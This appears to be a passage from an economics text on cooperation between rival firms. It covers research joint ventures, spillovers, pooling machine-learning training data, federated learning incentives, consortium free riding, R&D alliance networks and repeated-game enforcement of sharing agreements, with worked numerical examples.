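In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang distinguished between firms agreeing on how much each will spend on research and firms agreeing to share what they find. In their terms, firms in a research cartel coordinate their budgets but share no extra results. Firms in a research joint venture share all results but set their own budgets, and those in a research joint venture cartel share all results and coordinate their budgets. The joint research in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is a research cartel, because β stays the same.

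Sharing all results amounts to setting β to 1. If β starts at 0.2 in the example, the arrangements compare as follows:

| | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.63 | 10.23 | 12.3 |
| Coordinate budgets only | 1.59 | 11.06 | 13.2 |
| Share results only | 1.43 | 10.43 | 16.3 |
| Do both | 4.00 | 7.00 | 20.0 |

Sharing results alone or coordinating research alone makes customers slightly worse off, but doing both lowers the price by almost a third. Sharing alone weakens the incentive to do research, because a firm's result helps its rival as much as itself. Coordination alone leads firms with low spillovers to do less research, but once they share everything, it leads them to do more. Kamien and Zang (1993) restate this as a general result in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*. If all firms in an industry both share and coordinate, prices are lower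 and profits higher than if they do only one or neither.

The result is less robust when firms compete on price. Hinloopen shows that if *s* is below 2/3, firms that do both still do more research than firms with no agreement. They may do less if their products are nearly identical and there are few spillovers to begin with.

### Spillovers that firms choose

So far β has been fixed, except when firms agree to share everything. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest explaining what determines β, and give three influences. Basic research leaks more than specific development work. Results are easier to copy into a standardized product than into a distinctive one. Partners who run integrated laboratories can raise β to 1 among themselves. *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates* (Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders, 2003) studies the case in which firms choose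 the spillover rate.

Hinloopen proves that firms that set their budgets jointly want as much sharing as possible under both forms of competition. But each firm would still rather receive results than give them. Suppose the two firms in the example have promised to share everything and have each finished 1.43 units of research. If both keep the promise, each earns 16.3. If only one withholds its results, it earns 20.6 and its partner earns 9.1. If both withhold, each earns 12.5. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the know-how game, so the agreement needs a contract or some other means of enforcement.

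Firms may reject even an enforceable research agreement when their research leaks at unequal rates. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, finds that a firm prefers no agreement to full sharing with joint budgets when little of its own research leaks to its competitor but much of the competitor's research leaks to it. Such a firm already gets much of what the agreement offers and would have to give up its secrecy. Atallah predicts that firms will share fully and set budgets jointly when the difference in leakage is small, not cooperate when it is intermediate, and coordinate budgets without full sharing when it is large.

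### Using a rival's results takes research of one's own

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm with no laboratory receives the same share β of its rival's results as a firm with a good one. Real firms usually need people who understand the field before they can use what a competitor has found. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this ability "absorptive capacity" in 1990.

Absorption can overturn the model's main result. Suppose firm *i* gets β√(*xᵢxⱼ*) from its rival instead of β*xⱼ*, so a firm that does no research absorbs nothing. When both firms do equal amounts of research, the total cost cut is the same as before. But one more unit of A's research now cuts B's cost by only β/2 instead of β, and it cuts A's own cost by 1 + β/2 because it also helps A absorb more from B. With identical products and quantity competition, B gains only if its cost falls by more than half as much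 as A's, so B always loses, even when β is 1.

Joint choice then lowers research at every spillover rate. With β at 0.5 and the numbers used above, firms that choose separately do 4.00 units each and firms that choose jointly do 2.22. In the original model, each firm would do 2.22 either way. A high spillover rate is therefore not enough to show that joint budgets help customers, because that also depends on whether a rival can use the leaked research without much effort.

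### Rivals with the same owners

Two firms may consider each other's profits without any agreement if the same investors own shares in both. Ángel López and Xavier Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, studied this in a Cournot market with research and spillovers. If demand is not too convex, more overlapping ownership reduces both research and output when spillovers are low. It raises research but reduces output when spillovers are intermediate, and raises both when spillovers are high.

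We can see the three cases by adding a weight λ on the rival's profit to the formulas above, with the firms choosing research and quantity at the same time. As in the previous section, this weight makes each firm hold back its sales. Here it also encourages research, since some of the results leak to the rival. On balance, research rises with λ if β is above 1/3, and output rises only if β(1 + β) is greater than *b*γ.

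With *b*γ = 2, as in the example, output never rises. If β is 0.8, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increases research from 2.38 to 2.69 per firm, but the price also rises, from 9.48 to 9.72. If research cost half as much, output would rise once β passed 0.62. So common ownership can increase research as a joint budget does, but it also softens competition for customers, while a joint budget leaves the firms free to compete fully.

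### Deciding whether to pool training data

Sharing data raises a similar problem for firms that use machine learning. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) gives the example of taxi companies that use trip records to schedule drivers. If two companies pool their records, both get better schedules and lower costs, but each also faces a stronger competitor.

Their model has a learning curve and a market. A firm that trains on *n* records has an expected unit cost of

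*c*₀ + *h*/*n*ᵏ,

where *c*₀ is the cost with a perfect model and *h* sets how much there is to learn. The exponent *k* is above 0 and at most 1, and a lower *k* means a harder task. Doubling the data halves the avoidable cost *h*/*n*ᵏ when *k* is 1, but cuts it by only 29% when *k* is 1/2. Tsoy and Konstantinov derive an exponent of 1 for estimating the parameters of a known statistical model, and 1/2 from a standard bound on the accuracy of classifiers.

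Firm *i*'s price is 1 − *qᵢ* − *s* × *qⱼ*, where *s* is again the similarity of the products. (Tsoy and Konstantinov write γ for similarity and β for the exponent, both unrelated to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's γ and β.) Tsoy and Konstantinov's main model requires *s* to be below 1, so identical products are a limiting case, though an appendix on quantity competition allows *s* = 1. If *s* is zero or negative, so that the products are unrelated or complements, pooling is always profitable.

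The firms pool all their data if both expect higher profits, and otherwise pool none. By the rule about cost cuts, a firm agrees if pooling lowers its own cost by more than *r* times as much as its partner's. When *k* is 1, the ratio of the two cuts is the square of the partner's data divided by the firm's own. Under quantity competition the condition is therefore

(partner's data / own data)² > *s*/2.

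When the products are identical, a firm gains from sharing data only if its partner has more than 0.707 times as much data as it does, or 41.4% of the pool. At a similarity of 0.5, the partner needs more than half as much, or 33.3% of the pool. The firm with more data always has less to gain, so whether the two share depends on that firm.

Suppose two taxi companies sell identical products, the larger has 60,000 trip records and the smaller 40,000, and *h* gives them avoidable costs of 0.10 and 0.15. With all 100,000 records, each would have an avoidable cost of 0.06, a drop of 0.04 for the larger company and 0.09 for the smaller one. The larger company refuses to share because 0.04 is less than half of 0.09. If *s* were 0.5, its cost would have to fall by only a quarter of 0.09, so it would agree.

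The smallest share of the pooled data that a partner can hold before the other firm refuses depends on three things:

| Similarity *s* | Quantities, *k* = 1 | Quantities, *k* = 1/2 | Prices, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| 0.9 | 40.1% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| close to 1 | 41.4% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

All three of Tsoy and Konstantinov's general results hold here: firms pool data more readily when their products differ, when they compete in quantities and when the learning task is hard. (In discussing the first result, they write that γ is bigger when products are less similar, but by their own definition and theorem it is smaller.) A harder task does little to encourage pooling when products are close substitutes. For identical products under quantity competition, no permitted exponent brings the cut-off below 38.2%. Price competition matters more than task difficulty,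 and as products become identical it rules out pooling between any two firms with unequal data.

### Pooling part of the data

The larger taxi company's refusal depends on having to share all of its data or none. Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the firms bargain over what fraction each will share. They use Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two firms' gains. When the avoidable cost is small, the firm with less data shares all of it, and the firm with more data shares only part.

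In the taxi example, under their formula, the smaller company gives all 40,000 of its records and the larger one gives 20,000 of its 60,000. The larger company's cost still falls by 0.04, and the smaller company's falls by 0.05 instead of 0.09, so both gain. If the larger company has far more data than the smaller one, it shares almost nothing.

The smaller company could also pay the larger one to agree to full pooling. If *c*₀ is 0.2, full pooling reduces the larger company's profit by about 0.0017 and raises the smaller one's by about 0.021, roughly twelve times as much. Customers would benefit too, because the price would fall from 0.55 to 0.51. Tsoy and Konstantinov show more generally that under quantity competition, full pooling raises the combined benefit to firms and consumers if the firms' costs differed by no more than *s*/6 beforehand. Firms can therefore reject full pooling even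 when it would raise this combined benefit.

The conclusions hold under some changes to the model. If the two companies' typical trips differ, pooled records are less useful to each, but in the version that Tsoy and Konstantinov solve, the cut-off stays the same because both firms' savings shrink in proportion.

Changing the assumption about demand weakens the case for pooling data far more. If customers spend a fixed amount on taxis whatever the price, each firm's profit depends only on its costs relative to its rival's. Pooling makes those costs equal, so the firm with more data loses by pooling, however small its lead.

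### Firms that learn by deploying products

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, firms already have their data. But a company that runs warehouse robots gets data by putting robots to work, so an agreement to share data can change how many it buys. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) model two firms that buy machines in one period, learn from using them, and can buy more in the next. If the firms pool data, each machine's productivity in the second period depends on the total number both firms deployed in the first. Otherwise, it depends only on how many its owner deployed.

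When the price of output is fixed, pooling data raises the firms' total profit. They still buy too few machines early on, because each ignores how its data will help the other. Whether they buy more or fewer than they would without pooling depends on how long the technology keeps improving. Suppose the firms buy no machines in the second period. Without pooling, one more machine bought earlier would produce 1 unit in that period and its data would add 0.5 units to the output of the firm's other machines, so it would be worth 1.5 units. If pooling leaves little more to learn, the machine might produce 1.1 units and its data add only 0.02. It would then be worth 1.12 units, and the firm would buy fewer machines. If learning continues, the machine might produce 1.6 units and its data add 0.55, for a total of 2.15, and the firm would buy more.

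When two firms compete for customers, pooling can reduce both firms' profits. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and pooling raises each machine's output from 1 to 1.5. If each firm has 15 machines, pooling raises total output from 30 to 45 and the industry's revenue from 2,100 to 2,475. If each has 22 machines, output rises from 44 to 66, but revenue falls from 2,464 to 2,244. Tong and Manea prove that if the number of machines is fixed, pooling raises profits exactly when the larger output brings in more revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 1%.

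This seems to contradict Tsoy and Konstantinov, in whose main model two firms with equal data always gain by pooling. Firms compete on quantity in both models, but Tong and Manea's firms run every machine at full capacity, so they cannot respond to higher productivity by holding back output, as ordinary Cournot competitors would. Their result therefore suits an industry with a large fleet of machines that costs little to run, and is less convincing where firms can easily leave machines idle. In both models, equal firms gain nothing from pooling when customers spend a fixed amount, because revenue then stays the same however much the firms produce.

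Tong and Manea also solved the full game numerically for three kinds of demand, with purchases in both periods. In an elastic market and in one approaching saturation, firms gained from pooling their data and made slightly fewer early purchases, because each relied on the other's data. In a market where the price collapses quickly, pooling would have increased early purchases, but the firms were better off without it. The gain from pooling rose slightly with the number of firms in the elastic market, so more competitors did not always make pooling less attractive.

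Even when pooling benefits both firms, both have to sign up at the start. Neither gains by signing alone, so staying apart is always an equilibrium too. Tong and Manea assume the firms will choose the better equilibrium, which takes some coordination in practice.

### Training a shared model

Rivals can also train a model together without sharing their data. In federated learning, each organization trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only its changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Every participant gets the same model, so a firm that puts in more effort also improves its competitors' products.

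Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, ask how much artificial data each organization will generate to improve such a model. An organization gains when the shared model gets better and pays for the computing. It also suffers a competitive loss when its local model is better than a rival's, which the paper uses as a proxy for having contributed more. This loss is the gap between the two models' errors, multiplied by the intensity of competition between the organizations and by what the rival earns per unit of the gap.

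The weaker contributor pays the stronger one to offset the loss. Suppose the gap is 0.3, the intensity is 0.8 and each rival earns 10 per unit. The stronger contributor then loses 2.4 to competition. It gets back 1.2 at a compensation rate of 5 per unit, and the full 2.4 at a rate of 10. The payments always sum to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme on three standard sets of images. Stronger competition led organizations to generate less data and lowered their combined benefit, while a higher compensation rate raised both. Organizations generated more data but benefited less when their existing data differed more.

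The effect of competition in these tests follows largely from how the model defines it. The model has no customers, prices or quantities. Its formula lowers an organization's benefit for contributing more than its rivals, so more intense competition makes contributing less attractive. If all the organizations earn the same per unit, one organization's competitive loss is another's gain, and their combined benefit falls only because they generate less data.

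In Tsoy and Konstantinov's market, by contrast, the harm from a stronger rival depends on how similar the products are and on whether the firms compete in prices or quantities. A consortium would have to estimate that harm before setting a compensation rate. If two firms' products have a similarity of 0.9, a saving of 1 for the rival cancels a saving of 0.45 for the firm when they compete in quantities, and 0.76 when they compete in prices.

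## Consortia and networks of more than two rivals

The more members a consortium has, the less each one keeps of what its own effort produces. Suppose *n* firms run a joint laboratory and share its output equally. Each unit of effort produces output worth 1, and a firm that supplies effort *a* bears a cost of *a*²/2. A small increase in effort earns the firm 1/*n* per unit and costs it *a* per unit, so each firm stops at *a* = 1/*n*. Their combined profit would be highest if each supplied an effort of 1.

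| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Profit of each | Profit of each if all supply 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.5 |

When a new firm joins, the others cut their effort by as much as it adds, which economists call free riding. Ten firms therefore produce no more in total than two.

A firm working alone would supply 1 unit of effort and earn 0.5, so no firm needs this laboratory. Suppose instead that working together makes each unit of effort twice as productive. If ten firms could sign a contract on effort, each would earn 2. Without a contract, each supplies 0.2 and earns 0.38, less than the 0.5 it would earn alone. For ten firms to gain without a contract, joint work would have to be more than about 2.3 times as productive as working alone, compared with about 1.15 times for two firms. A consortium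 that could benefit every member may therefore never form, because the firms correctly expect each other to hold back effort.

### Rules, penalties and minimum contributions

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members leads them all to supply the best effort, but a rule that sometimes gives the output to an outsider can. Suppose the ten firms in the table share the output only if it reaches 10, and an outside party takes it all otherwise. If nine firms supply 1, the tenth earns 0.5 by also supplying 1 and at best nothing by supplying less. The rule does not require anyone to observe what any single firm did. But all ten supplying nothing is also an equilibrium, and if output came to 9.9, the members would be better off canceling the rule and sharing the output.

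A penalty applies to each firm separately. If a firm pays 0.9 for each unit of effort below 1, then one more unit of effort brings it 0.1 in output and saves it 0.9 in penalties, so it supplies 1 unit and pays no penalty. The penalty requires measuring each firm's effort.

A minimum contribution is cruder but can be effective. If the ten firms must each supply at least 0.5, each supplies exactly that and earns 0.375, which is three-quarters of the most they could earn, for half the effort, because the first units of effort cost least. Minimums suit contributions that the consortium can count, such as fees or the number of engineers on loan. They do little to protect quality, since a firm can meet the minimum by sending its weakest engineers.

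### Loyalty to the group

Many groups do better than the free-riding model predicts. In a January 2026 report in their series *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu explain this by loyalty. Their team has an output of *Q* = ω × (total effort)^β, which the *n* members share equally, and each unit of effort costs *c*. Member *i* then maximizes

*Q*/*n* − *c* × *aᵢ* + θ*ᵢ* × [φ_B × (the other members' total profit) + φ_C × *c* × *aᵢ*].

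Loyalty, θ, runs from 0 to 1. It makes a member value the others' profits, much as the dependence coefficient did, and discount the cost of its own effort. With Pant and Yu's default values of 0.8 for φ_B and 0.3 for φ_C, a fully loyal member counts 80 cents of every dollar the others earn and only 70% of the cost of its own effort.

The equations give these results for a team of five with the default settings in their simulations (ω = 20, β = 0.5, *c* = 2.5):

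| Loyalty of all members | Effort of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 6.79 |
| 0.9 | 3.62 | 7.97 |
| Joint optimum | 3.20 | 8.00 |

At 0.9, members work slightly too hard, because they ignore part of a cost that they still pay.

Pant and Yu's formula for effort without loyalty gives the team's total effort, not the effort of each member, as they present it. They also make an arithmetic error in their example of a six-person software team, where they put selfish effort at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their numbers give a total of about 65, or nearly 11 each. This exceeds the maximum of 10, so all six would work at full capacity without any loyalty, and the example contains no free riding.

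The model's printed payoffs also can't produce Pant and Yu's reported result that effort rises smoothly with loyalty in mixed teams. The payoffs subtract the same amount for every unit of effort, and only the total effort matters, so the most loyal members work up to their limit before anyone less loyal does anything. Subtracting more for each additional unit, as *a*²/2 does, would produce the smooth rise.

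Loyalty raised effort in all 3,125 combinations of settings tested in the model, and the median effort at a loyalty of 0.9 was 15 times the effort at 0.1. Both results follow from the payoff formula, so they aren't evidence about how loyal people behave.

### The Apache web server

Pant and Yu's real-world evidence comes from the Apache HTTP Server, a free program for running websites that volunteers began writing in 1995. Millions of people use it, but in an earlier study that Pant and Yu cite, the top 15 contributors made over 80% of the changes to its code.

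Pant and Yu divided the project's history up to 2023 into four phases. They used published accounts to set average loyalty, which fell from 0.82 in the first phase to 0.45 in the last, while the group grew from 8 people to about 50. The model then predicted efforts of 50.0, 35.9, 14.5 and 11.5 for the four phases. Pant and Yu judged that this matched the historical order, from a burst of effort at the founding to a gradual decline, and gave the model 60 points out of 60.

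The test was very easy to pass. In the model, lower loyalty and a larger group both reduce effort, so the inputs already implied a decline. Pant and Yu had also used the Apache case to choose the default values of φ_B and φ_C. They report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted efforts and the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, but any four numbers in decreasing order have a correlation of at least 0.77 with those ranks. All four predictions are also above 10, the maximum effort the model allows.

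Pant and Yu also examine the rewriting of the program for version 2.0, when five developers made about 70% of the changes in 2000 and 2001. They attribute this to the core group's high loyalty, but the same pattern would appear if those five had the most to gain, for instance in reputation. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of loyalty that doesn't depend on who contributed. Volunteers are also weak evidence about rival firms, whose managers answer to shareholders.

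### Networks of two-firm alliances

A consortium shares its results with every member, but many research alliances join only two firms, and one firm can belong to several alliances. In the late 1980s and 1990s, for example, the drug company Bayer had alliances with both Bristol-Myers and Hoechst, which had none with each other. Economists represent such alliances as a network in which each firm is a point and each alliance is a link between two points.

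Goyal and Moraga-González (2001), in *R&D Networks*, modelled firms that form links, then choose how much research to do, and finally compete for customers. Linked firms receive all of each other's results. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, restate the model with equations that are easy to solve. Take four firms with identical products that compete in quantities, where research of *e* costs *e*² and buyers would pay at most 10 more than the initial unit cost. If every firm has the same number of links, the results are:

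| Links per firm | Research by each | Fall in unit cost | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 4.43 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.16 | 5.82 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 5.44 |

Each link gives a firm its partner's research results, but the firm's own research also lowers that competitor's costs. One more unit of research raises a firm's sales by 0.8 when it has no links but by only 0.2 when it has three, so a firm with three links does much less research. When all four firms are linked, their costs are no lower than when none are, but their profits are higher because they spend less on research.

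Two links each would be best for profit, but the firms will form more. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring, so that A isn't linked to C and B isn't linked to D. If A and C add a link, their profits rise from 5.82 to 8.03 each, while B's and D's fall to 3.59. B and D then link too, which raises their profits to 5.44 and lowers A's and C's to the same level. Every firm is now linked to every other, and none gains by dropping a link, so all four keep earning less than they did in the ring.

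By contrast, Goyal and Moraga-González find that if the firms sell in separate markets, more links raise each firm's research and the full network is best.

The result for rivals depends on partners sharing everything. *Industry profit maximizing R and D networks* extends the model to partners who share only part of their results, and finds that the full network can then give the highest industry profit. In the four-firm example, if partners receive 90% of each other's results, each firm earns 5.72 with three links (the full network) and 5.68 with two. Separating joint projects from a firm's own research also matters. In *Hybrid R&D*, Goyal, Konovalov and Moraga-González (2003) find that when firms do both, more joint projects raise in-house effort.

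Heydari and colleagues drop the assumption that firms are equally good at research. When two of the four firms get only half as much from each unit of effort, a strong firm earns 4.74 in the full network. It would earn 4.92 if it dropped one of its weak partners, whose profit would fall from 4.89 to 2.50. Strong firms may then link only with each other, leaving the weak ones to do the same. In Heydari and colleagues' simulations, this split network is better for firms and customers together than the full one. Helping weak firms catch up can therefore do harm if it makes strong firms willing to link with them and the full network forms.

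### When links cost money

Goyal and Joshi (2003), in *Networks of collaboration in oligopoly*, studied a simpler kind of link, which costs each partner a fixed amount and lowers both partners' unit costs by a fixed amount. A network is stable if no firm wants to drop links and no two unlinked firms both want to form one.

In one example, firm B is linked to firms A and C, which are not linked to each other. Each link lowers both partners' unit costs by 1, and the three firms compete in quantities, with the same gap of 10 between the highest price and the initial unit cost. Before paying for links, B earns 12.25 while A and C earn 6.25 each. A and C would earn the same without any links, because B's larger cost advantage cancels out their own savings.

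The firms at the edge still don't want to leave. If A dropped its link, B and C would remain partners and A would earn 4. The link is therefore worth 2.25 to A and 3.25 to B, which sells more and so gains more from each cut in cost. If A and C also linked with each other, all three firms would earn 9, a gain of 2.75 each for A and C and a loss of 3.25 for B.

The line can't last, whatever a link costs. If the cost is below 2.75, A and C link. If it is above 2.25, a firm at the edge leaves. The stable networks are:

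| Cost of a link to each partner | Stable networks |
|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | All three linked |
| 2.25 to 2.5 | All three linked, or one pair and an outsider |
| 2.5 to 2.75 | One pair and an outsider |
| Above 2.75 | No links |

When a link costs 2, each firm ends up with 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 6.25 it would have if no firms linked. They link anyway because any two of them gain by getting ahead of the third.

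In a 2000 working paper, Goyal and Joshi find a similar pattern with more firms. Any stable network that is neither full nor empty consists of one group of firms that are all linked to each other, plus outsiders with no links. A star, in which one central firm is linked to all the others and the others have no links among themselves, can last only if the central firm pays the others. With such payments, a star can last in a four-firm version of the example when a link costs between about 2.52 and 2.64. At a cost of 2.6, the central firm must pay each of the other three at least 0.8.

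These results depend on how firms compete and what links cost, so the theory doesn't predict one network shape for all industries. If firms with identical products compete on price, they form no costly links, because a firm earns nothing when its partner has the same costs. Lichter, Griffin and Friesz (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Perspective on Network Topologies*, show that with nonlinear costs and altered payoffs, a stable network can have any feasible pattern of links per firm.

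### Estimating knowledge gains and rivalry

To find out whether a partner's research helps a firm more than a rival's research hurts it, we need to know both who works together and who sells to the same customers. In *R&D Networks: Theory, Empirics, and Policy Implications*, Michael König, Xiaodong Liu and Yves Zenou (2019) used a panel of research collaborations and annual company reports to estimate a model in which a firm's output rises with the output of its research partners and falls with that of its product rivals. Each effect has its own coefficient. They used the estimates to work out which firms' research a government should subsidize.

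In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the same two effects for US firms between 1980 and 2001. They measured how close firms were in technology and, separately, in their product markets. They found both effects, and the gains from other firms' knowledge were larger than the losses to rivals. Their estimates cover knowledge that reaches other firms by any route, so they don't show how much a formal alliance adds.

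Estimates based on actual links may also overstate the benefits of alliances, because successful firms may choose each other as partners. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) addresses this by jointly modelling how firms choose partners and how much research they do. Its data cover 1,150 firms and 5,576 links, each between two firms that traded at least one patent from 1980 to 2014. Firms had just under 10 partners on average, and fewer than 1% of possible pairs were linked. However, firms that trade patents don't necessarily do research together, and many of these pairs were probably not rivals.

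Goyal and Moraga-González's model suggests that rivals may form too many links. *Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes*, which also uses data on research collaborations, presents a model in which firms instead form fewer links than would be best for society. Partners' efforts to expand are complementary in this model, so a link encourages activity rather than reducing it. Whether governments should encourage more alliances therefore depends on how an extra partner changes a firm's own research.

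### Who joins and who stays out

Even when a contract can solve free riding among members, firms may prefer not to join. Suppose each unit of research is worth 1 to each of the ten firms in an industry, whether or not they belong to the consortium, and an effort of *a* again costs *a*²/2. A firm on its own supplies 1 unit. If *m* firms sign a contract, each supplies *m* units, because they take into account the benefit to all *m* members.

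| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

All ten firms would be far better off in a full consortium than with none. But a firm that left it would earn 81.5 instead of 50, as long as the other nine kept the consortium going. A firm gains by leaving any consortium of more than three, so at most three firms stay.

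The firms could agree that the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. A firm that refused would then get 9.5, so signing would be the better choice. The difficulty is that if one firm did refuse, the other nine could earn 41.5 each by going ahead without it. If the tenth firm expects them to do that, it won't sign. (A consortium can also fail for lack of coordination, as with the technology standard that no firm gains from adopting alone.)

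Outsiders do best when they get the results for free and worst when members keep them to themselves. The members may then want to keep others out. Goyal and Joshi compare their networks with an earlier model by Francis Bloch, in which firms form groups and each member's costs fall as its group grows. Bloch found that the firms split into one large group and one small one. With six firms, five join together and the sixth stays on its own.

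Suppose five of six firms form a group, each member lowers every member's unit cost by 1, and the highest price buyers would pay is 30 above the initial cost. The five insiders then earn 31.0 each and the outsider earns 2.5. If the sixth firm joined, all six would earn 26.4 each. The outsider wants to join, but the insiders refuse because it would gain access to everything they share while adding little. If the group had to accept any firm that applied, as in a model by Sang-Seung Yi, the sixth would join and each of the original five would lose 4.6.

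## What makes cooperation between rivals last

Penalties and minimum contributions need someone to enforce them. Where nobody can, rivals may still punish each other by refusing to cooperate in future. Whether that threat is strong enough depends on three payoffs from the know-how game in the first section:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a firm earns by withholding while its partner shares (8).
- *R*, the reward, is what each firm earns when both share (6).
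- *P*, the punishment, is what each firm earns when both withhold (3). It is also each firm's outside option.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose the firms play the game repeatedly, with no last period, and each shares until one withholds, after which both withhold forever.

1. A firm that always shares earns *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ).
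2. A firm that withholds earns *T* now and *P* in every later period, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).
3. Sharing is at least as good if *R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 8, 6 and 3, the threshold is 0.4. The threat is believable because mutual withholding is a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game.

| | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest δ |
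|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how game | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Larger joint gain | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Larger market, which also raises *T* | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Better outside option | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Cournot example from the first section | 1,936 | 1,764 | 1,600 | 0.51 |

A firm with a better outside option is less reliable because it has less to lose. The condition has to hold for each firm. If only A's outside option rises to 5 and both firms have a δ of 0.5, B would share but A would not, so cooperation fails. A firm close to bankruptcy may also have a low δ because it needs cash now.

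The payoff of 1 that a betrayed firm earns doesn't appear in the condition, but it matters when cooperation begins because it determines how much a firm risks by sharing with a partner it doesn't know.

### Delays and end dates

A period in this game lasts as long as the partner takes to notice a defection and react. If that takes one year, a firm that discounts profit by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.4. If it takes *L* years, the condition becomes 0.9^*L* ≥ 0.4, so sharing survives a delay of up to 8.7 years. With the better outside option, the limit is 3.8 years.

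A merger or a new technology may also end the partnership, even if neither firm betrays the other. If the partnership continues with probability *p* after each period, a firm weights the next period's cooperation by *p* × δ. With a δ of 0.9, cooperation in the know-how game requires a *p* of at least 0.44, or at least 0.74 with the better outside option.

A known end date does more damage to cooperation. In the last period, neither firm has future cooperation to lose, so both stop cooperating. Because they expect this, they also have no future cooperation to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. An uncertain end date avoids this as long as there is always a high enough chance of another period.

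The backward argument holds only if each firm is certain how the other will reason. In 1982, David Kreps and three other economists showed that a small chance of facing a partner who always responds in kind can keep self-interested players cooperating until near the end. A fixed-term alliance can therefore work for most of its life, though firms should expect trouble in its final months.

### What the folk theorem shows

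The folk theorem, a group of related results, generalizes the calculation. In the version relevant here, sufficiently patient players who observe each other's past choices can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its one-period equilibrium payoff, which is 3 in the know-how game.

Mutual sharing, which gives each firm 6 per period, is one such outcome. In another, B shares in every period while A shares only in every second one, so A averages 7 and B averages 3.5. With a δ of 0.9, B accepts this if refusing would leave it with 3 per period forever. Mutual withholding in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

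So the theorem shows that self-interested rivals *can* cooperate without a contract. It doesn't predict that they will, or that they will divide the gains evenly. The firms still have to settle on one equilibrium among many, which takes negotiation, precedent or luck. (The same threats can also support an agreement to fix prices.)

### Bad luck, forgiveness and renegotiation

A firm can usually see how a joint project is going, but not what its partner has withheld. Suppose the project fails in 10% of periods when both firms share and in 70% when one withholds, and that the payoffs in the table are averages over good and bad luck. If the firms stop cooperating for good at the first failure, two firms that always share will stop after ten periods on average. With a δ of 0.9, the partnership is then worth about 4.6 a period to each firm instead of 6.

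The firms would do better to withhold for two periods after a failure and then start again, which is worth about 5.6. One period would be too short, because a firm gains 2 by cheating and its expected future loss would be only about 1.5. With two periods, the expected loss is about 2.6, which is more than the gain.

When both firms follow this arrangement, every punishment falls on an innocent partner, and both know it. If they therefore left failures unpunished, cheating would be profitable. Edward Green and Robert Porter used similar reasoning in 1984 to explain why price wars could break out in a cartel where nobody had cheated.

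Some cheating is too hard to detect for any threat of this kind to work. If cheating raised the failure rate only from 10% to 20%, even a permanent end to cooperation would cost a cheating firm about 1.4 in expected future profit, less than the 2 it gains by cheating.

Mistakes also cause trouble when each firm judges the other's behaviour for itself. Under tit for tat, a strategy that Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous, a firm shares at first and then copies its partner's last move. If A wrongly concludes that B withheld, A withholds next, B withholds in the following period, and the two keep alternating. Each firm's payoff averages 4.5 until another mistake changes the pattern.

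Overlooking some offences breaks the cycle, but overlooking too many gives a partner reason to withhold. A partner that withholds once gains 2. If the other firm retaliates in the next period, the partner earns 1 instead of 6, a loss of 5. With a δ of 0.9, the expected loss exceeds the gain as long as the firm overlooks no more than about 55% of offences.

The possibility of renegotiation also casts doubt on the threat to end cooperation permanently. After a real betrayal, both firms would earn 6 by starting again and only 3 by carrying out the threat, so both have a reason to renegotiate. A firm that expects cooperation to resume soon won't be deterred by the threat.

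A better arrangement punishes the cheat in a way the victim prefers. For one period the cheat shares while the victim withholds, so the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 8. Then both share again. The victim has no reason to forgive early, because 8 is more than the 6 it would get if both shared. The cheat accepts the punishment if δ is at least 0.4, and the same δ deters it from cheating in the first place. Between real firms, the punishment might be a cash payment or unpaid engineering work.

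### Trust that falls faster than it recovers

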